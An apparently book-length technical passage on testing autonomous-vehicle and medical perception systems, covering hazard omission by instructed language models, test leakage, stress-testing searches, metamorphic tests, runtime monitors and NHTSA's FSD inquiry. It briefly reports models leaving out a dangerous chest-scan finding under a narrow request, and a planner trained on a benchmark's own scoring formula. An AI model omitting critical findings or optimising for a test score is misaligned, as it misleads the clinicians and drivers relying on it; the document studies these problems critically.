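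In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, chose among five driving strategies for these scenes and picked an acceptable one in 52% of cases. This rose to 71% when a second model, which had the list of hazard types, first examined the scene and passed on a warning. But all the test hazards came from that list, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a hazard missing from it.

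### Hazards that the instructions do not mention

In a well-known psychology experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether AI models similarly miss things when given a specific task. He wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung compressing the heart. He then gave four models three different instructions.

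When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None reported it when told to report only the nodule.

The last result mainly shows that the models follow instructions. The result for the assessment request is more worrying, because that request resembles an ordinary one from a doctor and doesn't forbid mentioning other findings. In a repeat of that test, the models completed the nodule assessment in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well if only the nodule assessment had been graded. Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in all nine cases with usable answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of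 cases, even under the restrictive instructions.

The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenes. When asked only for the status of the vehicle ahead, the four original models still reported another hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. Shin suggests that the driving hazards were more conspicuous. Since both sets were text, they test which details a model reports, not whether it can see them. He also placed a star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models to count ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it in 96% of cases when asked to describe everything in the picture.

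An ordinary object detector takes no instructions, but its class list has a similar effect. The wheelchair detector that recognises only people will not report a dog, however clearly the dog appears in the image. A test set should therefore include hazards that neither the instructions nor the class list mention. For a model that takes instructions, the tester can run each case twice, once with the wording that users will see and once with an open request. If the hazard appears only in the second answer, the model can recognise it but the product will leave it out. If the hazard appears in neither answer, the model may have failed to perceive it.

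Shin also tried having a second model check the first model's report against the original description for missing critical findings. It recovered the omitted finding in all 24 cases, and raised three false alerts in 24 other cases with no dangerous finding. This is promising, but a hospital would need a much more precise estimate of the false-alert rate before adding such a check to every scan.

### Leakage into training

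Keeping each recording entirely in the training set or the test set matters most for rare classes, because a single drive may supply several of the nine donkey images. But splitting by recording and keeping the test labels secret don't always prevent leakage. Embacher and colleagues hold SearchAD's test labels on a private server, but the images come from public datasets, so a model may have trained on them for another purpose. ExceptionDrive's scenes may also have been used in training. It has 850 original scenes, the same number as nuScenes' public training and validation sets combined, and Xu and colleagues list nuScenes among AutoVLA's training data. A planner that had memorised the human driver's path through one of these scenes might repeat it and drive through the new hazard, in which case leakage would make the model look worse.

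Leakage often shows up as a much better score on old test cases than on new ones of the same kind from unfamiliar places. Comparing the files' digital fingerprints can reveal exact copies. When Shin did this after his experiment, he found that two of his 12 source images were duplicates, and a visual check found two more that weren't X-rays. Removing them didn't change his main result. Neighbouring video frames have different fingerprints even when they look almost identical, so the team also needs to compare what the images show.

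### Labels that experts dispute

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked five annotators whether paths from a planning model called Poutine added any danger in 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset. For each scene, the annotators saw the model's path and the human driver's. The three annotators who were researchers on the project agreed in 79% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The other two were less consistent, partly because they found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a line on a picture. The researchers had already removed scenes with obviously uncertain futures, so agreement on the full set would probably be lower.

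A team can find disputed labels only if at least two people label each case independently. If they disagree about a fifth of the cases, one model's two-point lead over another may depend on whose labels the team used. Dropping the disputed cases would raise agreement, but it could also remove the hardest scenes. It is better to report them separately and show how the score changes under each set of labels.

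Waymo's raters scored example paths for each scene, and a model's score depends on how closely it follows a highly rated path. Using their own method, Sun and colleagues found added danger in 40% of even the highest-scoring plans. They asked annotators to flag every plausible threat, so this figure isn't a crash rate. It still shows that two scoring methods based on human judgement can disagree widely about the same plans.

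### Edits that give the answer away

An edited image may contain a sharp edge, a change in noise or an unusual texture where the hazard is, and a model can learn to detect these artifacts instead of the hazard. *LARAD* (2026) warns that training on pasted objects encourages this, and *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) says that such models may then do worse on real objects.

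Edited images need more than a visual check. Forensic software can use compression and noise to locate edits, and *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) tests this on pictures in which the altered object looks ordinary. A neural network might pick up the same traces. Automated reviewers also miss visible faults. In *EditInspector* (2025), GPT-4o detected significant editing faults with a balanced accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

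A sham edit is a better check. The tester runs the same editing process without adding a hazard, then sees whether the model reacts. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) did this by adding plain ovals to street scenes and removing objects. Luo and colleagues' account of ExceptionDrive describes no sham edits, so some of the small changes in the planned paths could be reactions to the editing itself.

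A model's score can also help show whether traces of editing give away the answer. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) replaced an object in one view of a room with the same object seen from another angle, then asked AI models which object didn't fit with a second view. The best single model was right in 34% of cases, compared with 85% for people and 8% for guessing. The editing traces therefore didn't give the answer away in most cases, though they may have helped in some.

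### Test sets that go stale

A public test set becomes less useful as developers train for it. The planner Poutine scored 7.99 out of 10, the highest of the Waymo entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, and its developers had used the test's scoring formula as the reward in training. Sun and colleagues found that 65% of Poutine's plans added some danger, compared with 51% for another planner, RAP. But they had to rebuild Poutine, and they matched their copy to the scores of a version called Poutine-Base, so their result can't show that training on the formula caused the problem.

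If a system's score keeps rising on the old test set but stays flat on new cases, the system may be overfitting to the old set. Sun and colleagues provide new cases through a server whose hidden test set changes over time. A company can do the same internally and keep its old cases only to check whether earlier faults have returned. But at the yield Waymo reported, collecting 100 replacement clips a year of a hazard that appears in one in a thousand mined clips would take 43 million miles of driving. A small developer will therefore have to stage or edit most of its replacements.

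## Searching automatically for failures nobody listed

Staged and edited scenes contain only the hazards that somebody thought of. An algorithm can search for others by running thousands of tests and using each result to choose the next one. For example, the pairwise grid did not reveal that the detector misses a crossing lorry in low sun at 60 metres. To find this failure, a search could start from a low-sun scene in which the detector's confidence dips slightly, move the lorry a little, and keep moving it in whichever direction lowers the confidence further.

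### The search loop

| Part | Purpose | In the lorry example |
|---|---|---|
| Space of disturbances | Sets what the search may change, and how far | Sun height, distance, trailer colour |
| Simulator or image generator | Turns each choice into sensor data | Renders the camera images |
| System under test | Processes the data | Detector and tracker |
| Failure measure | Scores how close the system came to failing | Lowest confidence for the lorry |
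| Search rule | Uses the scores to choose the next test | Changes one value in the worst scene so far |

The failure measure works best as a graded score, because a pass-or-fail result gives the search no direction until it hits a failure by chance.

People still decide which conditions the search can vary. It can find a combination of those conditions that nobody listed, but if smoke isn't one of them, it will never reveal that a car drives into smoky fire scenes.

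### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) extended it to perception in *How Do We Fail?*. They tested a lidar system made up of a detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and added simulated rain, which removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false reflections.

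The harm that one rainy lidar sweep does depends on what the tracker has already seen. The researchers therefore treated the search as a sequential decision problem:

1. The state is the system's current estimate of where the surrounding vehicles are and where they are going.
2. The search chooses a disturbance by picking a random seed, a number that fixes exactly what the rain does to the next sweep. The same seed always produces the same rain, so engineers can replay a failure.
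3. The system processes the altered sweep, and the simulator returns the probability p of that disturbance under the rain model.
4. The search receives a reward. This is 0 if the system has failed, log p if it has not failed and the scene continues, and a large penalty, −α, if the scene ends without a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours the failure whose whole sequence of disturbances is most likely. Suppose one failure needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, and another needs three with a probability of 0.2 each. The products are 0.005 and 0.008, so the second failure has the higher total reward (−4.8 against −5.3). The penalty α stops the search from choosing very likely rain that causes no failure.

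Monte Carlo tree search picks the seeds. It builds a tree of possible sequences, tries new branches, and returns more often to those that have earned high rewards. Delecki and colleagues counted a failure when the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or when all five of the most likely predicted paths ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. They ignored errors that also occurred without rain. The table gives the share of scenes in which each search found a failure.

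| Simulated rain | Adaptive stress testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy (20–40 mm per hour) | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Lighter (5–15 mm per hour) | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Lighter, counting only wrong predictions | 29.3% | 21.9% |

The comparison slightly favours adaptive stress testing. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so random search could have made 50% more attempts in the same time. Running adaptive stress testing on all 123 scenes takes about a week on one desktop computer.

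In one failure, a car beside the test vehicle pulled away from a traffic light and drove straight ahead, but the simulated rain made it appear to be turning into the test vehicle's lane. This error could make a real car brake hard for no reason.

The researchers also tried an attack that deletes the lidar points the detector relies on most. It found failures in 69.1% of scenes, but it removed a larger share of the affected vehicle's points than adaptive stress testing did. In a simpler demonstration with one target vehicle, the attack removed 112 points and hid the vehicle completely. Adaptive stress testing removed only 15, all from one sweep, and the system then predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. Each point in that demonstration had an independent 10% chance of disappearing, so every extra missing point made a pattern nine times less likely. Real spray tends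 to hide neighbouring points together, and a model that allowed for this might rank the failures differently.

Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on ships and on planning by language models, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). Newer reward formulas for driving include the distance to vehicles in front, behind and alongside, so the search gets graded feedback before any collision.

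Language models can also guide a search. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one model writes a scenario and a second criticises it before a simulator runs it. If the result is close to an edge case, the first model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it tries something new. The researchers group the results to find what the failures have in common, which suggests possible triggering conditions. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses a language model to design perception tests, but its simulator has no camera or lidar. The tests corrupt the car's list of nearby traffic directly, so they can show how the car responds to an error but not whether a real sensor would cause one.

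### Metamorphic testing

Delecki and colleagues could recognise a failure because people had already marked the vehicles in nuScenes. Such labels are expensive, and detailed labelling for one driving benchmark took more than 90 minutes per image. Metamorphic testing does without them. The tester states how the output should respond to a known change of the input, then counts the violations. If f is the perception system, T the change to an image x, and g the expected change to the output, the rule is

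f(T(x)) = g(f(x)), within a stated tolerance.

Suppose T mirrors a picture that is 1,920 pixels wide, and the detector reports a pedestrian between 300 and 360 pixels from the left edge. In the mirrored picture, the pedestrian should appear between 1,560 and 1,620 pixels. If the detector reports nobody within, say, ten pixels of that position, the tester records a violation. If 10,000 unlabelled pictures produce 80 violations, the detector made at least one error in each of those 80 pairs of pictures, though the test doesn't show which output was wrong. If the detector misses the pedestrian in both pictures, the tester records no violation, so a low count is not evidence that the detector misses few people.

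Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, applied the idea to the content of street scenes. Their tool starts from labelled photographs. It can recolour a car, which should leave every label unchanged, or paste in a car or pedestrian from another photograph, which should change the labels only where the new object appears. It works out the new labels automatically, in well under a second per image.

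Five systems that label every pixel each processed 150,000 altered images. A run counted as a violation if the system's score fell by at least one percentage point, and only 1,210 of the 750,000 runs did. Added cars caused 877 violations, added pedestrians 280 and new colours 53. In one case, an added pedestrian hid part of a bus, and the system relabelled the bus as a train. The two systems with the highest scores on the original benchmark accounted for more than half of the violations, so a better benchmark score did not make a system more consistent.

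The same kind of rule can test a robot's behaviour. For example, a robot looking for a chair should not do better when it sees less. But *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes a case in which a simulated robot overlooked a chair when it had its full field of view, and found it sooner when the testers cut that view to 75%.

### Searching with rendered and generated images

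A renderer can build a whole scene from a list of values, so a search can change the scene's content as well as its weather. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test models that answer questions about pictures of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The paper's tool, ISU-Test, describes each scene by values such as the driver's build, the lighting, the position of a phone and the direction of a baby seat, and these values also supply the correct answers.

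The failure measure is the weighted share of correct answers. A mistake about a seat belt or child lowers the score by 0.10, and a mistake about a drinks can lowers it by 0.05, from a maximum of 1. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds roughly to two safety-related mistakes in one scene. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenes with the lowest scores, changes single values or combines values from two scenes, and tests the resulting scenes. It also favours scenes that differ from earlier ones. The table compares ISU-Test with random scenes.

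| System | Any mistake: ISU-Test | Any mistake: random | Threshold 0.8: ISU-Test | Threshold 0.8: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

Search helped most with serious failures. For Gemini, search found scenes with any mistake about 1.6 times as often as random testing did, and scenes that fell below the stricter threshold ten times as often. A fifth model, MoonDream2, failed on every scene at both thresholds, so random testing did just as well, and a team whose system fails that often does not need a search yet.

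An image generator can produce more varied surroundings than a renderer, but it gives testers less control over them. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept a photographed vehicle unchanged and used a diffusion model to replace everything around it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the picture matches a written description. At each step, the researchers adjusted the noise in the direction that increased the detector's error. This requires access to the detector's internal calculations, whereas ISU-Test needs only a system's outputs.

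In 6.58% of the generated images, the detector missed the vehicle, misclassified it or reported objects that were not there. The missed vehicles tended to be in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain. When the detector called a car a truck, a common reason was that part of the road was visible behind the car's roof. These patterns can guide further tests, but Zarei and colleagues give no error rate for images made without the adjustment, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

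They also asked GPT-4o to explain the errors, using a heat map of the areas that had influenced the detector. On car images where the detector had made no error, the explanations usually suggested errors that had not happened (the true negative rate was only 17%). Testers should treat such an explanation as a guess to check, for example by removing the supposed cause from the image and running the detector again.

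### Finding the errors that matter to the planner

A search that tests only the detector will find many misses that would not change how the car drives, such as failing to detect a parked car on a side street. To find the misses that matter, testers can put errors into the planner's list of objects and see whether its plan becomes dangerous.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) first ran each simulated drive with correct detections, then hid one vehicle at a time from the planner. When this caused a collision, they repeatedly shortened the time the vehicle was hidden to find the shortest period that still caused one. A random search then restored some of the missed detections with small errors in position and direction, keeping a change only if the standard detection score rose and the car still crashed.

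In a left-turn scenario, there was only one missed detection out of 390, and the average position error was 6 cm. The detection score was 0.98 out of 1, but the car still crashed. Across the scenarios, the errors occurred mainly when the vehicles were close together, and an average over the whole drive hides that timing. A team therefore cannot infer from a high detection score that its planner will be safe.

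Testers may invent errors that the detector would never make. To avoid this, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, trained a network to imitate a real detector's mistakes. Given the true objects and a map, the network produces a list of detected objects with realistic omissions, duplicates and wrong positions or speeds. A search then adjusts the network's internal variables to bring the planner's path closer to another road user. Each variable may move at most κ standard deviations from its average. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planner's three-second path led to a collision.

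| Detector | Real detections | Typical imitated errors | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The first two columns of results are close, so the imitation closely reproduces the planner's usual collision rate. With the loosest limit, the collision rate for BEVFormer was 85% higher than with typical imitated errors. Many of the dangerous plans involved sudden braking or acceleration. Hanselmann and colleagues found that the errors behind the collisions were generally no larger than DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings.

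The researchers built the planner themselves as a simple prototype, and the test did not let it correct its path as new images arrived. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a commercial car would perform. The method is more useful for sorting a developer's own list of misses, because it separates errors that lead to a collision from those that do not.

### Unrealistic failures and repeated failures

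A search that rewards failure will also find failures caused by faults in the simulator. When Woodlief and colleagues reviewed images that had caused violations, they judged between 0% and 75% of them unrealistic, depending on the system and the size of the drop in score. Some showed a car pasted on top of a pedestrian, or a car with no shadow. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use the term "false alarms" for simulated failures that do not recur in the real world. They also warn of "false confidence" when a simulator is easier to handle than the real world and so hides failures.

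One remedy is to limit the search to likely disturbances, as adaptive stress testing and EMPERROR do. But a model of what is likely comes from existing data or someone's assumptions, so a strict limit may exclude the rare events the search is meant to find. In the EMPERROR results, more than half the additional collisions appeared only when the limit was looser than κ = 1. A team should examine the likely failures first and have a person review the others instead of discarding them.

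A search may also find the same weakness hundreds of times. To check for this, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failing scenes by appearance and measured how many groups each method reached. When Gemini had to describe the scene in its own words, ISU-Test reached 86% of the groups and random testing reached 24%. When the systems answered fixed questions, both methods reached at least 95%. Search found more failures there, but hardly any groups that random testing had missed. The appearance of a scene is also a poor guide to why a system failed. For three of the systems, the most common mistake was getting the direction of the baby seat wrong, which accounted for up to 45% of wrong answers. Testers should therefore group failures by the type of mistake as well as by appearance.

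The best check is to recreate the failure physically. Sorokin and colleagues rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real car, using three people and a baby doll, which took up to six hours. The lighter BMW prototype was right on both versions or wrong on both for 89% of the answers they compared. This is encouraging, but agreement can be high even if no failure recurs. If the system got one of 12 answers wrong in every rendered scene and none wrong in the real car, the agreement would be 92%. A team should report separately how many of the rendered failures also occur in the real scene.

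Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 132 compared simulation directly with reality, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The lighter BMW prototype failed on 62% of the scenes that ISU-Test chose and on 30% of the random ones. Both tests used the same system, so the difference comes from the method of choosing scenes. Even the 30% does not estimate the failure rate in real driving, because the random scenes, like the test grid, do not reflect how often each situation occurs.

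Finding plausible failures isn't enough to estimate how likely a system is to fail. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned their system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors caused no collision in any scenario. The search then found errors that caused collisions, and most of these were fairly likely under their error model. But small random changes to the errors often prevented the collision, which suggests that each failure occupies only a small region among the possible errors. The total probability of failure depends on the size and number of all such regions, including those the search never reached. Estimating it from the failures found would require correcting for how the search chose its tests.

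A search that stops finding failures may have run out of time or become stuck in one part of the search space. In the experiment by Woodlief and colleagues, the number of large violations was still rising after 150,000 altered images.

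## Testing whether the system notices that it cannot see

Even a long automatic search misses some failures, so a released system will sometimes receive inputs that nobody tested. The runtime monitor then has to detect that perception has become unreliable, and the fallback has to respond, for example by slowing down, stopping or handing control to a driver. Both can fail, so each needs its own tests.

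### Four kinds of monitor

| What the monitor measures | When it raises an alarm | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | The network's highest confidence score falls below a threshold | The network is confidently wrong, or has missed the object and has nothing to score |
| Distance from training data | The input's features lie too far from those of the training examples | The network makes a mistake on a familiar-looking input |
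| Disagreement between sensors | One sensor reports an object and another does not | Both sensors miss the object |
| Image quality | Brightness, edge detail or a similar measure leaves its normal range | The picture is clear but shows something unfamiliar |

A network can be confidently wrong because of how it calculates confidence. Many networks give each class c a raw score z and convert the scores with a formula called softmax:

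confidence in class c = e^(z_c) / (sum of e^z over all classes)

If the raw scores for car, truck and person are 12, 7 and 6, the confidence in "car" is 99%. Scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the same confidence, because confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. An unfamiliar object can therefore score low for every class and still be classified as a car with near certainty. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) notes that raw scores work better than confidence for detecting unfamiliar objects in practice.

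Confidence is even less useful when the network misses an object altogether. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested monitors for such misses on nuScenes lidar recordings. In 15% of the 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. The paper measured how often a monitor gave a frame with such an error a higher alarm score than a frame without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using low confidence as the alarm scored 0.44, worse than chance. This is probably because misses are more common in crowded scenes, where at least one object is usually easy to detect.

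Distance from the training data, measured to the 50 nearest frames without a miss, scored 0.62. The best monitor, a small network trained to recognise misses from the detector's internal activity, scored 0.70. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it had to raise an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. About 18% of its alarms would then be right, hardly better than the 15% for a monitor that raises an alarm on every frame.

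A monitor may not need to read a network's internal activity. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors for a system that draws a map of the lanes from camera images. On the same scale, the best monitor that flagged unfamiliar internal features scored 0.73, and one trained to predict errors from internal features scored 0.78. A monitor that used only the finished map scored 0.83, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. A developer should compare any complex monitor with a simple one that checks the system's outputs. A buyer who cannot inspect the network can still build a useful monitor from those outputs.

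### Combining monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three monitors for a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were inside the operational design domain (ODD). The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The third looked for unusual values in the detector's final layer.

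| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of the detector's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image quality | 19.1% | 20% |
| Final layer | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

The detector made an error on 20% of the 2,212 simulated images. Together the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught about half of the errors, but 31% of all images were rejected unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain was close to the sum of their separate gains. But rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, and only the final-layer monitor did much better than random rejection. The ODD monitor has another justification, because the developer makes no promise outside the ODD, even for images the detector gets right.

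The results changed when the researchers degraded the images. In the thickest artificial fog, the image-quality monitor rejected 95% of images, although the detector was wrong on only 29%. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the monitor missed about 85% of the detector's errors. Testers should report a monitor's results for each kind of degradation, because an average over fog and blur would hide both problems.

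### Scores on road-anomaly test sets

Much of the research on unfamiliar objects uses road-anomaly test sets, in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to an unexpected object. The method being tested gives each pixel a score for how unusual it looks, and researchers usually report two figures.

Average precision summarises how well the scores rank unusual pixels above normal ones. The tester lowers the alarm threshold step by step and averages the precision over all levels of recall. Suppose the first and third of five ranked pixels are unusual. Precision is 1/1 at the first pixel and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is their mean, 0.83.

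To measure the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, the tester lowers the threshold until the method flags 95% of the unusual pixels, then calculates the share of normal pixels it also flags. Setting the threshold this way normally requires the test labels. A car has to use a threshold fixed in advance, which may catch far fewer than 95% of the unusual pixels on new roads.

The table gives the false-alarm rate at 95% detection for several methods, as reported by Nayal and colleagues and in *LARAD*. Where the two sources disagree, it gives both figures.

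| Method | RoadAnomaly, 60 images | Another test set |
|---|---|---|
| OoDDINO | 2.1% or 4.8% | 7.7% (SMIYC anomaly track) |
| LARAD | 4.0% | 11.6% (Fishyscapes Lost and Found) |
| PixOOD | 4.3% | 54.3% (SMIYC anomaly track) |
| RbA | 4.9% or 6.9% | 82.4% (ADE-OoD) |
| cDNP, no extra training | 9.8% | 39.2% (ADE-OoD) |
| InternImage-L, no extra training | 61.6% | 69.4% (ADE-OoD) |

On RoadAnomaly, results range from about 2% for the best trained method to about 62% for InternImage-L, which uses an existing network without further training. That gap is weak evidence about training in general, because cDNP also needs no further training and reaches 9.8%. The variation in results between test sets is more worrying. PixOOD looks excellent on RoadAnomaly but flags more than half of the normal pixels on the SMIYC anomaly track, which has 100 test images. ADE-OoD differs even more from RoadAnomaly,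 because its images come from general photo collections.

Sixty images are enough to reject a very weak method, but not to choose between one with 2% false alarms and one with 5%. If a monitor finds the unexpected object in 57 of 60 images, its detection rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 99%. The millions of pixels add little precision, because pixels in the same image are not independent. Large objects also dominate the pixel-level score, so a method could flag 95% of the unusual pixels and miss every small piece of debris. Because researchers chose the images for their unexpected objects, the set cannot show how often a monitor would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive.

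Larger sets exist, but they are still small for this purpose. The SMIYC obstacle track has 327 test images (Yan and Elger, 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*), and ComsAmy, which covers more kinds of weather, has 468 (*ClimaOoD*). Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, provide 52 real driving scenes recorded with several kinds of sensor in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. They found that unfamiliar objects remain a major challenge for current 3D perception systems. To measure a false-alarm rate, a developer also needs many hours of ordinary driving from its own fleet.

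### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a monitor detects 95% of those frames and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. These rates count whole frames, so the pixel figures above cannot supply them. In a million frames:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 19,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,093 |

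Only 95 of the 20,093 alarms are right, or about 1 in 200. At ten frames a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every five seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly 200 times lower.

Combining frames can help because an unfamiliar object usually stays in view for a while. If each object is visible for three seconds, or 30 frames, the car meets one about every eight hours. Suppose the monitor alerts the driver only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The driver would get a false alert about every three and a half hours, and about three alerts in ten would be right. The monitor would still catch almost every unfamiliar object, but waiting for two more frames would delay the alert by 0.2 seconds, in which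 a car at 110 km/h travels 6 metres.

But false alarms in consecutive frames are not independent, because the frames show nearly the same scene. LARAD's false alarms included distant mountains, which could stay in view for minutes. If each false alarm lasted two seconds, the same 2% of frames would produce one false alarm every 100 seconds, and waiting for three frames would remove almost none.

Using several frames instead of one can help only slightly, as Yatbaz and colleagues found on nuScenes. Their best monitor's false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 82% to 76% when it used four frames spanning 1.5 seconds instead of one. With a larger set of internal features, four frames gave no improvement, and eight frames spanning 3.5 seconds reduced the rate from 83% to 77%. Just after a sudden loss of view, most of the frames still show a clear road, which may delay the alarm, although the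 monitor doesn't have to wait for the whole window to pass. Testers should therefore measure both false alerts per hour on continuous recordings and the delay after a sudden loss of view.

### A test specification from NHTSA's questions to Tesla

On 2 July 2026, the US regulator, NHTSA, sent Tesla 24 requests about FSD (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The requests are part of an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must do before it can seek a recall, and which followed nine crashes in poor visibility (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and it could ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential.

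The questions about visibility convert easily into a test plan. In the table below, the left and middle columns are based on the letter, and the right column gives a suggested way to take each measurement on a track.

| Quantity | What NHTSA asked for | Possible track test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | The maximum in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Approach a stationary car and record when the system first reports it |
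| Classification distance | The maximum in the same conditions | Record when the label becomes correct and stays correct |
| Speed accuracy | The accuracy of relative speed in the same conditions | Follow a car whose speed is known |
| Recognition time | From when the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | Compare the system's log with a separate camera and a visibility meter |
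| Alert time | From first detection of the condition until the alert | Film the display and record any sound |
| Handover time | From the alert until the system disengages | Record the time and any braking or steering |
| Unrecognised conditions | Those the system cannot recognise | Add each known one to the test, then search for others |

NHTSA also asked for the fog density or visibility range for each distance, because "fog" covers a wide range of conditions. For two versions of Tesla's monitor, it requested the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test examples with glare, fog or dust. It asked separately what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking, and whether those changes had caused more misses.

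A developer who uses this list has to add pass marks, because the letter contains none. The developer should also add rain and darkness. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility leaves out conditions that the car's wipers or headlights can deal with, but some cameras may be outside the area the wipers clean.

The driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked for the studies behind that decision. A driver looking out of a side window may miss a silent yellow message. Elon Musk has claimed that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA asked Tesla whether this and other public statements were accurate. A driver who believes this claim may take longer to respond. Testers should therefore measure response times with ordinary drivers who do not know when the alert will come.

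### A timing budget at motorway speed

Suppose a driver who relies on the alert is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) towards a fog bank that hides a stopped vehicle. The times below are illustrative assumptions.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fog comes into view until the monitor recognises it | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| Recognition until the alert | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Alert until the driver brakes | 2.5 s | 76 m |
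| Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5.1 s | 78 m |
| Total | 8.9 s | 194 m |

If the fog first comes into view 150 metres before the stopped vehicle, the car hits the vehicle at about 83 km/h. Every extra second before braking adds 31 metres to the stopping distance. If a monitor took 3.5 seconds to collect eight frames, the car would travel 107 metres before the monitor sent any alert.

The fallback can recover some of that distance. If the car starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², as it alerts the driver, it hits the vehicle at about 47 km/h instead. If it brakes at 6 m/s² from that moment without waiting for the driver, it stops after about 118 metres and avoids the crash.

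But a car using the monitor in the base-rate example would be dangerous if it braked hard at every alarm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) dismisses a controller that always brakes and stops as a trivial solution, and calls for one that interferes as little as possible. A practical compromise is to match the response to the evidence. A brief alarm could make the car leave a larger gap, a longer one could make it slow down and alert the driver, and a confirmed loss of view could make it stop. Hodge and colleagues also say that developers should plan the response to each alert before release.

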